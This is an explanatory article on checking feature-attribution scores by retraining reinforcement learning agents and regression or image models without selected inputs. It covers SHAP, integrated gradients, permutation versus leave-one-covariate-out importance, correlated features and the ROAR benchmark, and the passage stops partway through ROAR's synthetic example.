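# Retraining agents with masked inputs to test which features they need

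## What the test measures: attribution scores, masked inputs and random seeds

Retraining with masked inputs tests which information a learning agent needs for its task. An experimenter hides one or more of the agent's inputs, trains new agents from scratch without them, and compares their performance with that of agents trained with every input. Statisticians use the same procedure on prediction models. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the procedure can be used to check attribution methods, which score how strongly each input affects a trained agent's actions.

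An attribution score describes a single trained agent, whereas retraining with masked inputs tests how well a particular training method can learn the task without those inputs. People often mistake one kind of result for the other.

### A cart, a pole and four numbers

In cart-pole, a standard exercise in the field, an agent pushes a cart left or right along a short track to keep the pole hinged on top from falling. At every time step the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is tipping. Each number is a feature. The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, and it is now usually a neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes policies as either deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each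 action.

Suppose that each step with the pole up earns a reward of 1, and that the episode ends when the pole falls or the cart runs off the track. The return, the total reward in an episode, is then the number of steps the agent survives. Since chance plays a part, what matters is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, which Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

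where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=1$ and episodes that end, this is just the average total.

Training starts from random network weights, and the agent explores partly at random. The random seed is the number that determines both, so different seeds produce different policies, sometimes very different ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues varied only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. If one masked agent does worse than one full agent, that is therefore very weak evidence that the agent needs the masked inputs. The discussion of the trading agent later on covers how many runs a comparison needs.

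### What integrated gradients and SHAP compute

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, starts from a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for "nothing here". For cart-pole a natural choice is a motionless cart in the middle of the track with the pole upright. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual observation $x$. At each point it takes the gradient, the rate at which the network's output $F$ changes with feature $i$. It averages those rates and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

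$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.5 at the baseline and 0.9 at the observation, the four scores sum to 0.4.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Begin with the average output when no feature is known. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in expected output at its turn. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders (24 of them for four features). In symbols, with $n$ features in the set $N$ and $v(C)$ the expected output when only the features in $C$ are known,

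$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

Integrated gradients and averaging over orders can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be changed gives each input half. They call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, which seems right and is a reason to be careful about treating a ranking of features as a measurement.

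Computing $v(C)$ also requires choosing how to fill in the missing inputs, because a network built for four inputs cannot run on two. Lundberg and Lee define $v(C)$ as a conditional expectation, which fills them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. To make the computation easier, they often approximate this with values drawn independently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the Shapley axioms do not determine which choice is right.

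The choice between conditional and independent filling affects what a high score means. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$, with binary inputs that are always equal. With conditional filling, $x_2$ gets a score of $x_1/2-1/4$, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. With independent filling, it gets zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent filling is the correct notion of dropping a feature. However, independent filling gives the network combinations of values that never occur together, a problem that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as "out-of-distribution".

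Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent filling both give a score of zero to any input that the network ignores, so a non-zero score shows, without any retraining, that the network's output depends on that input. A zero score does not prove that the network ignores the input. When the pole is exactly upright, for example, its angle equals the baseline value, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero even if the policy depends heavily on the angle in other states.

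A large attribution score shows that the agent's decisions depend on a feature, but not whether that dependence helps the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that crosses a city and reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. Its policy is to turn left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. The sign correctly gets a large score because it determines which way the agent turns, but the agent would arrive just as soon without it.

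Attribution scores for a value function are even less directly related to performance, because the function estimates future return rather than choosing actions. In one of Beechey and colleagues' small grid worlds, the best action is "north" in every square, so knowing its coordinates can't improve the agent's performance. The vertical coordinate still gets a Shapley value of −0.5 in one starting square, because knowing it changes the *predicted* return from 8.5 to 8.

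Published work does move from claiming that a model uses a feature to claiming that the feature is relevant. *Compositional Q-learning for electrolyte repletion with imbalanced patient sub-populations* (2021) applies SHAP to estimated action values in a variant of cart-pole and ranks cart position highest. It notes that the pattern agrees with prior intuition and takes the result to suggest that the policies "rely on relevant features". "Rely" is a fair description of the value estimates, but showing that the features are relevant requires a different experiment.

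### Three questions under the word "causal"

People who say that a feature "causally matters" to an agent may have any of these in mind:

- Does changing this input change this policy's action?
- Does this training procedure need the input in order to reach a good return?
- Does the variable cause the reward in the world or, for an agent that learns by copying a demonstrator, the demonstrator's action?

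These questions can have different answers for the same feature. Suppose a warning lamp on the cart lights up when the pole leans more than five degrees, and the agent receives the lamp's state as a fifth feature. A trained policy may well react to the lamp, in which case flipping its input changes the action. New agents trained without the lamp would probably perform just as well, because the pole's angle carries the same information. The regression in the next section deals with this redundancy. The lamp affects whether the pole falls only through the policy's response to it.

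Agents may not need the cart's position even though it affects their reward. Running off the track ends the episode and loses reward, but if episodes are so short that the cart never gets near the edge, agents trained without the position will do as well as those trained with it.

Of the quantities listed, attribution methods explain only the policy's action. Janzing and colleagues explicitly treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and separate those inputs from the real properties of the object they describe. Because of this separation, they can compute attributions without any causal knowledge of the outside world, and the attributions don't show what causes what in that world.

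Combining several attribution methods still tests only the trained network. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues used SHAP, gradients and hand-made test inputs to study a controller for industrial air compressors. They concluded that system pressure and the demand forecast dominate the policy's decisions. Since all three techniques probe the same network, their agreement is good evidence about that network, but it doesn't show whether a controller trained without the forecast would waste more energy.

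### Two drops in performance

Features can be masked at two points, producing two quantities with similar names but rather different meanings. Let $S$ be the set of features to hide.

The evaluation-time drop takes one trained policy and hides $S$ while it acts:

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi,S)=J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\setminus S}).$$

Here $\pi_{\setminus S}$ is the same network with the same weights; only its inputs have changed.

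The retraining drop compares averages over separately trained agents:

$$\Delta_{\text{retrain}}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}J(\pi_k)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}J(\pi_k^{-S}).$$

The policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ come from $n$ training runs with all inputs, and the policies $\pi_1^{-S},\dots,\pi_m^{-S}$ come from $m$ runs of the same procedure with $S$ hidden from the first training step onwards.

The evaluation-time drop and the retraining drop can differ widely. In an invented example, a cart-pole policy survives 500 steps normally but only 30 when the experimenter sets both velocities to zero, so the evaluation-time drop is 470 steps. Twenty agents trained without velocities average 450 steps, and twenty trained with them average 490, so the retraining drop is 40 steps. These results are consistent because the first policy depended heavily on velocity, while agents trained without it learned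 to balance the pole almost as well using the other inputs.

The retraining drop compares two groups of agents, one trained with all inputs and one trained with some masked, so no agent loses an input after training. Using the same seeds for both groups does not turn this into a comparison of the same agent with and without the input. Once a masked agent takes a different action from its unmasked counterpart, it collects different experience, and the two runs then have little in common except the seed number. The sample size is therefore the number of trained agents. Running a thousand test episodes measures $J$ very precisely for one policy but still gives a result for only one seed.

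Statistics has closely related measures for both quantities, which *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines for prediction models. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, is the test loss of a model refitted without a feature minus the test loss of the original model. Conditional feature importance keeps the original model and replaces the feature with a fresh draw that preserves its relation to the other inputs. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) prove that if both models are optimal for squared-error or cross-entropy loss, a non-zero LOCO means the feature carries information about the target beyond what all the other features carry.

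A prediction model retrained without a feature still learns from the same rows of data. But a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so masking an input also changes which states it visits and how soon it finds a reward. If the agent performs worse after retraining, the cause may be missing information, harder exploration or an optimiser that got stuck. Calling a feature "necessary for training" therefore means that a given procedure needs it to reach a stated performance, though a better procedure might manage without it.

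The evaluation-time drop can also be large for a useless feature. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts $x_1-x_2$ on data where the two inputs are always identical and neither is related to the target. The model therefore always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, with an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling $x_1$ alone raises the error to 3, entirely because it creates combinations of inputs that never occur in the original data.

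Beechey and colleagues avoid such combinations with a more careful mask. When only the features in $C$ are available, they let the agent act on the average of what its policy would do across all the states compatible with them, weighted by how often the policy visits each:

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)}\big[\pi(a\mid s')\big].$$

They then measure expected return. A feature's contribution can still be negative. In a simulated taxi task, revealing the destination while hiding the passenger's location makes the taxi more likely to leave for the destination without the passenger. This result describes one fixed policy. Similar interventions are discussed near the end, in connection with game-playing agents.

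### The protocol

A retraining test of an attribution ranking runs roughly as follows.

1. Fix the task, the learning algorithm, the network, the length of training and the performance measure. Train agents with all inputs on many seeds.
2. Compute attribution scores for each of these agents on the states it visits. Scores vary from state to state and can be positive or negative, so take absolute values, average them within each agent, and then average across agents.
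3. Before any retraining, write down how many features to hide, which ones they are, and how large a drop will count as a loss (say, a tenth of the full agents' mean return).
4. Train new agents from scratch without the top-ranked set. Train others without a random set of the same size, and others without the bottom-ranked set of that size. Use the same number of seeds and the same training budget throughout.
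5. Compare the returns of the groups, agent by agent, including their spread.

The test's conclusions depend mostly on its control groups. Hiding any three inputs out of twenty may hurt performance a little, so the drop after removing the top three has to be compared with the drop after removing three at random. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison central to its design for image classifiers, requiring an attribution method to beat a random guess. A second control removes the lowest-scoring features. If this hurts performance as much as removing the highest-scoring ones, the ranking has failed as a guide to which features training needs, even if it describes the individual networks well.

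When an agent has few features, a random control set can easily match the top-ranked set. Cart-pole has four features, so a random set of one is the top-ranked feature a quarter of the time. Drawing several random sets helps, as does running all 16 subsets. Lundberg and Lee describe an early form of Shapley attribution for linear models that retrains on every subset of features and compares the resulting predictions. An agent with 17 inputs would require 131,072 subsets, each with its own batch of seeds, which explains why later methods use a single trained model and fill in values for the missing features.

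Step 2 may show, before any retraining, that the top-ranked feature differs between agents. In that case, the same task and procedure have produced policies that depend on different inputs, and no single ranking describes them all. Averaging across agents still gives a set of features to hide, but it might not be the top set for any one agent.

The reason for step 3 is that an experimenter who tries a dozen feature sets and reports the one with the largest drop will find a large drop, even if only from seed noise.

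### Choices that change the answer

Researchers can mask a feature by deleting the input or replacing it with a constant. Deletion is the cleanest option, but it shrinks the network's first layer, so the masked agents have slightly fewer weights and start from different random values. A constant keeps the architecture intact but can badly mislead a policy that has already been trained. In cart-pole, for example, an angle of zero means the pole is upright, so masking the angle with zero gives the policy a false reading whenever the pole is tilted. Retraining largely removes this problem. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way, and a network that receives the same number at every step of training can learn to do so.

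A third option is to replace the input with noise. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes a version for prediction models, in which the experimenter shuffles a feature's values and then fits a new model to the shuffled data. In its comparisons, this ranks features in much the same order as leaving the feature out. That result may not fully carry over to agents, because a network has to learn to ignore a noisy input. This may take time, and with a fixed training budget the delay can make it look as if the agent needs the feature.

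Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward from the observation. The critic guides the policy's updates during training and is not used afterwards. If the experimenter hides velocity from the policy but not from the critic, the policy cannot react to velocity, but velocity still influences its training. This set-up is sensible for testing which sensors a robot needs outside the simulator. To test whether the training procedure needs velocity at all, the experimenter must hide it from the critic too. The two versions can give different drops in performance for the same feature, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which networks had the mask.

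Hiding one feature at a time tends to understate the importance of information that several features share. Hiding them as a group corrects this. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such tests, lists both leave-one-feature-out and leave-one-group-out refitting, and notes that refitting takes more computation than perturbation, which needs only one fitted model. For an agent, the natural groups are usually physical, such as everything about the pole or every velocity. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses such groups in simulated robot tasks where the agent receives only positions or only velocities.

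That benchmark's fully observed reference agents used a network without memory. An agent with memory can work out a velocity from two successive positions, so whether it needs velocity as an input depends on the architecture. If a comparison changes both the inputs and the memory, it can't show which caused the difference. The benchmark also searched for good training settings in every environment, with five seeds per setting. This puts the masked agents at less of a disadvantage than reusing settings tuned for the fully observed ones. Ewald and colleagues define LOCO with the learning procedure held fixed, which is a cleaner definition, but part of the drop in performance may then come from poorly matched settings. Retuning comes closer to measuring what the task requires, though it takes many more runs.

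### Necessary and sufficient

Removing features tests whether they are necessary. If agents trained without $S$ miss the stated threshold, $S$ is necessary for that training procedure to reach it. Testing whether $S$ is sufficient requires retraining the agents with everything except $S$ hidden and checking whether they still reach the threshold. In statistics, the single-feature version of this second test is called leave-one-covariate-in, and it compares a model that has one feature with a model that has none.

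A feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Ewald and colleagues use a target that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the target, but both together predict it perfectly, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If an agent instead receives two exact copies of a useful signal, each copy is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the agent can use the other.

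*xplainfi* calls the one-feature-in test rarely useful in practice because it reduces to the association between one feature and the target, which simpler tools can measure. This objection is weaker for agents, because there is no simple table of associations between an observation and a return that depends on hundreds of later actions, and because people care about groups of more than one feature. Training agents on positions alone is a direct way to find out whether positions are enough to balance the pole. A high attribution score for velocity in an agent that had both would not answer that question.

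## A regression with known coefficients: what happens when features overlap

Simulated data make it possible to check importance scores against a known answer. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the statisticians Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou generated an outcome from ten features:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\epsilon .$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation $\rho$ the experimenters could set. Since the features share a scale, their coefficients give a natural ranking. $x_{10}$ is at the top, followed by $x_9$ and then $x_1$ through $x_5$, which are tied, and $x_6$ is at the bottom.

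The experimenters fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with 20 hidden units, and ordinary linear regressions to data sets of 2,000 points each. They ranked the features by score and averaged the ranks across data sets.

### Permuting a feature in the fitted model

Their first scoring method was permute-and-predict, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The experimenter shuffles one column of the data so that each row gets another row's value, runs the fitted model on the shuffled data, and records how much the error grows. This is the regression counterpart of the evaluation-time drop.

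With $\rho=0$, all three kinds of model gave the right ranking. With $\rho=0.9$, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Linear regression kept the right order. In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, the effect of a weak correlation disappeared in larger samples, but under strong correlation the pair's average rank stayed at 5 or above even with 5,000 points, when it should have been 4 given its coefficients.

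Hooker, Mentch and Zhou attribute this to extrapolation. When $\rho=0.9$, a large $x_1$ almost always comes with a large $x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the pairing, so the model must predict on combinations that were rare in training. For example, if a model's inputs include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

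They tested how a forest handles such points with a simpler outcome, $y=x_1+\epsilon$, and a second feature, $x_2$, that was correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect on $y$. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that fall in the same leaf. Consider a shuffled point with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$, far from any data. In some trees, its leaf includes training points where both features are low, and in others, points where both are high. Some trees therefore predict roughly 0.1 and others roughly 0.9, so their average is well above the correct 0.1. Shuffling $x_2$ thus changes the forest's predictions, and $x_2$ gets a sizeable score even though it has no effect on $y$. Neural networks have a different problem. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on data of this kind varied much more away from the data than near it, and that variation inflates the scores.

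The inflation is less certain for neural networks than for random forests. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose for the random forest but stayed close to their uncorrelated values for the neural network, which had fitted the data almost perfectly. A network that has learned the true linear function will extrapolate correctly, but few policies are as simple as a linear function.

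### Fitting one more model

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou compare four alternatives, each of which needs at least one additional model:

- Drop and relearn: delete the feature and fit a new model.
- Permute and relearn: fit a new model to shuffled values of the feature, which keeps the number of inputs the same.
- Conditional permutation: the conditional feature importance of the previous section, with an additional model to generate values that are plausible given the other features.
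- Condition and relearn: generate plausible values and also fit a new model to them.

On ten data sets of 200 points each, the two conditional methods gave the same ordering as the other two, up to sampling noise. All four lowered the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when those features were correlated, whereas permute-and-predict raised it.

The two methods also rank features differently on real data. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high under permute-and-predict but low under permute-and-relearn, presumably because other weather and calendar columns contain much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the top features by permute-and-predict might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher under permute-and-relearn.

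Drop-and-relearn is the LOCO measure from the previous section. The idea is old in classical regression, but the name and the general method come from Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They split the data in half, fit a model $\hat\mu$ to one half, and refit it there without feature $j$ to get $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$. On each point $(X,Y)$ in the other half they compute the extra error:

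$$\Delta_j=|Y-\hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)|-|Y-\hat\mu(X)| .$$

One demonstration used 200 observations of 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. A lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, selected those five and 12 irrelevant ones. Refitting the model without each of the 17 in turn gave confidence intervals for the median extra error that were well above zero for the five relevant variables and around zero for the other 12.

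That is an impressive result, but the 500 variables were independent, so none could stand in for another. The intervals also apply only to one pair of fitted models and leave out how much the results would vary if the models were refitted. Leaving this out would be a serious problem for reinforcement learning agents, because refitting variation includes the variation between random seeds.

Retraining can also produce false positives. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou added noise features to the original ten, each correlated with one of them but carrying no further information about $y$. To test whether the noise features mattered, they compared forests trained with them to forests trained with shuffled versions. A test at the 5% level should give false positives 5% of the time, but in many settings this one gave far more, especially when there were many noise features, because shuffling also destroys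 their correlation with the real features. Replacing the noise features with plausible values instead of shuffled ones kept the false positive rate near 5%.

The warning applies to dropping features as well as shuffling them, which is why the paper treats condition-and-relearn as close to a gold standard. An earlier version, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), recommended removing features but did not include this warning. For agents, a small drop in performance after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the hidden feature carried useful information, even when the drop is statistically significant.

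### The algebra of two correlated features

Two features are enough to show why relearning lowers the scores. Suppose that $y=x_1+x_2+\epsilon$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Split $x_2$ into the part that $x_1$ predicts and a remainder $e$:

$$x_2=r\,x_1+e,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(e)=1-r^2 .$$

Substituting this into the outcome gives

$$y=(1+r)\,x_1+e+\epsilon .$$

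A linear model refitted without $x_2$ therefore gives $x_1$ a weight of $1+r$ and leaves only $e$ unexplained, so its mean squared error rises by $1-r^2$. The rise is 1 when $r=0$ but only 0.19 when $r=0.9$, because raising the weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 1.9 recovers most of the accuracy lost by removing $x_2$.

Suppose we instead keep the original model and permute $x_2$, replacing it with an unrelated value $x_2'$ of the same variance. The error then rises by $\mathbb{E}[(x_2-x_2')^2]=2$, whatever the correlation. The rise is 2 rather than 1 even for independent features, because shuffling adds noise as well as removing information. Removing both features and refitting raises the error by the variance of their sum, $2+2r$.

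| Correlation $r$ | Permute one feature, same model | Retrain without one feature | Retrain without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 1 | depends on the model's weights | 0 | 4 |

At $r=0.9$, the two single-feature retraining drops add up to 0.38, a tenth of the drop for the pair. Anyone who looked only at the single-feature results would conclude that neither feature matters much, even though together they account for all the predictable variation in $y$.

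Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, extend the calculation to $p$ equally correlated features. They take the square root of the rise in error and find

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_i=\beta_i(1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, $\Delta$ runs from 0 for independent features to 1 for identical ones, and $c$ is the share of the missing coefficient that each remaining feature absorbs. ($\Delta$ isn't the correlation itself: for two features, $\Delta=0.63$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9.) The formula for $c$ is a conjecture, but it fits their simulations closely. With two features, rescaled to unit variance, the result reduces to $1-r^2$. Random forests followed the same trend less exactly.

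The last row of the table, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, matters most for interpreting trained policies. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same prediction on every real data point, so models with weights 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 are equally accurate. But permuting $x_1$ raises their squared errors by 2, 8 and 18 respectively.

Suppose training happened to produce the model with weights 2 and 0. It depends entirely on $x_1$, and an attribution method that gives $x_1$ all the credit is right about it. But a new model trained without $x_1$ simply puts the weight on $x_2$ and loses nothing, so the retraining drop is zero. The drop for $x_2$, which the original model really does ignore, is also zero. **A retraining drop of zero therefore cannot show that the original model ignored the feature.**

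Ewald and colleagues show that, for optimal models under cross-entropy loss, a LOCO score of zero means that the feature carries no information about the target in the data beyond what the other features carry. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so this holds only approximately for them.

### The case for keeping permutation

Permuting $x_1$ revealed the original model's dependence on it, and retraining did not. Bladen and colleagues describe this as the difference between "predictive sensitivity" and "model necessity", and favour neither. Much of the case against permutation depends on the analyst wanting to learn about the process that generated the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou say this is their aim and set aside the "model audit", in which an analyst takes a fitted model as given and describes its behaviour. Checking an attribution score for a particular policy is much closer to an audit.

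Permutation can also be defended as a measure of the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, regard LOCO's dependence on correlation as a bias and propose a corrected version, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the rest. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect predictor under squared error, unrestricted permutation gives exactly twice this corrected value. But highly correlated data contain little information about what would happen if the features were independent. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the corrected value cannot be estimated under perfect correlation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) questions whether an importance measure should ignore correlation, since that depends on what the analyst wants it to capture.

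Permutation also has a statistical advantage over retraining. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that permutation uses the same imperfect model on both sides of the comparison, so much of the model's error cancels. Retraining compares two separately fitted models, whose errors need not cancel. The errors in permutation cancel only if the shuffled inputs stay within the range of combinations that the data cover. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable, so an analyst can avoid the extra computation of retraining and still check the scores.

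Another approach is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back, and convert back to the original scale. A large $x_1$ then stays large if $x_2$ is large. In the ten-feature simulation with $\rho=0.9$, the correct restricted score is 0.0332 for $x_1$ and 0.1756 for $x_3$, which has the same coefficient. The ratio is about 0.19, which is roughly $1-r^2$. The match is not exact because the features are uniform and the formula assumes a linear relation between them. The linear model and the neural network came close to the correct scores, while the forest was more erratic.

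The results on Boston house prices are less clear. For a linear regression with interaction terms, unrestricted permutation gave a zoning variable a score of about 220, although the total variance of the prices was only 84. The restricted method cut the score to 0.72, but a second restricted method, which generates artificial "knockoff" copies of the features, still gave 54. Both methods aim to prevent extrapolation, so the wide gap between their scores suggests that the choice of replacement values is far from settled.

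Restricted permutation needs a model that predicts each feature from the others. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) remarks that this seems odd for a method meant to avoid additional fitting. But fitting a regression for one sensor takes much less computation than training an agent again. Restriction also brings back the problem with copies. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$, the only plausible value for $x_1$ is the one it already has, so the score is zero even for the model that puts all its weight on $x_1$. Of the methods compared here, only unrestricted permutation detects that this model depends on $x_1$, and it does so with impossible inputs.

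### Removing groups and averaging over subsets

When features overlap, the simplest way to fix the retraining test is to remove them as a group. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that LOCO extends to several variables at once without conceptual difficulty. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou call removing pairs of features together and then relearning the most reliable check they know of, because no combination of the single-feature scores recovers the joint effect.

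*iLOCO* (2025) turns this into a score by adding the two single-feature drops and subtracting the drop for the pair. In the two-feature example with $r=0.9$, the score is $0.19+0.19-3.8=-3.42$. A strongly negative score indicates important features that overlap. Independent features score zero, and the two coin flips from the previous section, which predict the target only in combination, get a positive score.

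Testing pairs is not always enough, because when a feature has three copies, removing any two still doesn't reduce performance. The experimenter has to know which features belong together, such as a robot's correlated sensors or neighbouring pixels in an image. With ten features and 20 seeds per set-up, the full agents and the ten single removals take 220 training runs. Adding all 45 pairs brings the total to 1,120, and testing all 1,024 subsets would take 20,480. If the ten features fall into four natural groups, the full agents and the four group removals need only 100 runs.

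With averaging over subsets, the experimenter doesn't have to choose which features to group. A Shapley-style calculation with retraining averages over the orders in which features can be added, as SHAP does, but it fits a new model for every subset and credits each feature with the average improvement in accuracy from adding it. In the two-feature example with $r=0.9$, $x_1$ explains 3.61 units of variance when added first and 0.19 when added second, so it averages 1.9, as does $x_2$. With exact copies, each feature gets 2, whereas LOCO gives both zero. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticises LOCO for missing the value of a group in this way.

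But averaging can also credit a feature that no good model needs. If $y=x_1+\epsilon$, and $x_2$ has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, then $x_2$ explains 0.81 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. Averaging gives it about 0.4 of the total of 1.

SHAP avoids retraining by using a single fitted model, but this can bring extrapolation back. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a SHAP value of 448 for the tax rate on a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0. Some of the predictions used to calculate that SHAP value were as low as −1,000.

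Retraining on every subset of features would not recover the original model's weights, even with unlimited compute. When two features are exact copies, each gets a score of 2 whether the original weights were 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, because retraining does not use those weights.

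## Image classifiers retrained on masked pixels: the ROAR benchmark

An image classifier can take more than 100,000 numbers as input, so nobody can retrain it without each pixel in turn, let alone without every subset of pixels. In 2018 Sara Hooker (not Giles Hooker, who ran the regression study) and colleagues at Google Brain used retraining to grade the attribution methods that compute importance scores, rather than to compute the scores themselves. They reasoned that a network trained without the truly important pixels should do badly. They called the benchmark RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR.

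### Why they retrained

The usual test at the time, introduced by Wojciech Samek and colleagues, measured how much a trained network's accuracy dropped at evaluation when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced with a neutral value. The test takes little compute, but a photograph with a large share of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network failed because it lost information or because the input was strange.

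Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the fall in accuracy came from the network's unfamiliarity with damaged images. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image. A network trained on intact images had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact test images and 0.5% on damaged ones. Networks trained from scratch on damaged images reached 63.53% on damaged test images. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 percentage points, so most of the information needed for the task remained in the other tenth of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so this is the same redundancy as in the regression example, on a much larger scale.

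### The procedure

ROAR applies the same treatment to pixels that an attribution method has chosen:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the original images.
2. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method, and rank the pixels within each image.
3. Replace the top-ranked fraction of each image's pixels with the mean colour. The fractions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
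4. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average.
5. Compare the result with two controls: removing pixels at random, and removing those picked by a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that detects edges without using any network.

An attribution method scores better when accuracy is lower. The experiment needed 540 altered data sets to cover 18 ways of ranking pixels, three image collections and a reverse version that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. With five networks trained on each data set, the total was 2,700. Five were enough because accuracy hardly varied between runs (63.53 ± 0.13 for the random removal above), but agents' returns vary far more from seed to seed.

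### Sixteen features, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with a known answer. Each data point has 16 features, generated as

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0 .$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ are fresh draws from a normal distribution for each point, while the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ stay fixed. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so four features carry the signal $z$, and all 16 carry the shared noise $\eta$.

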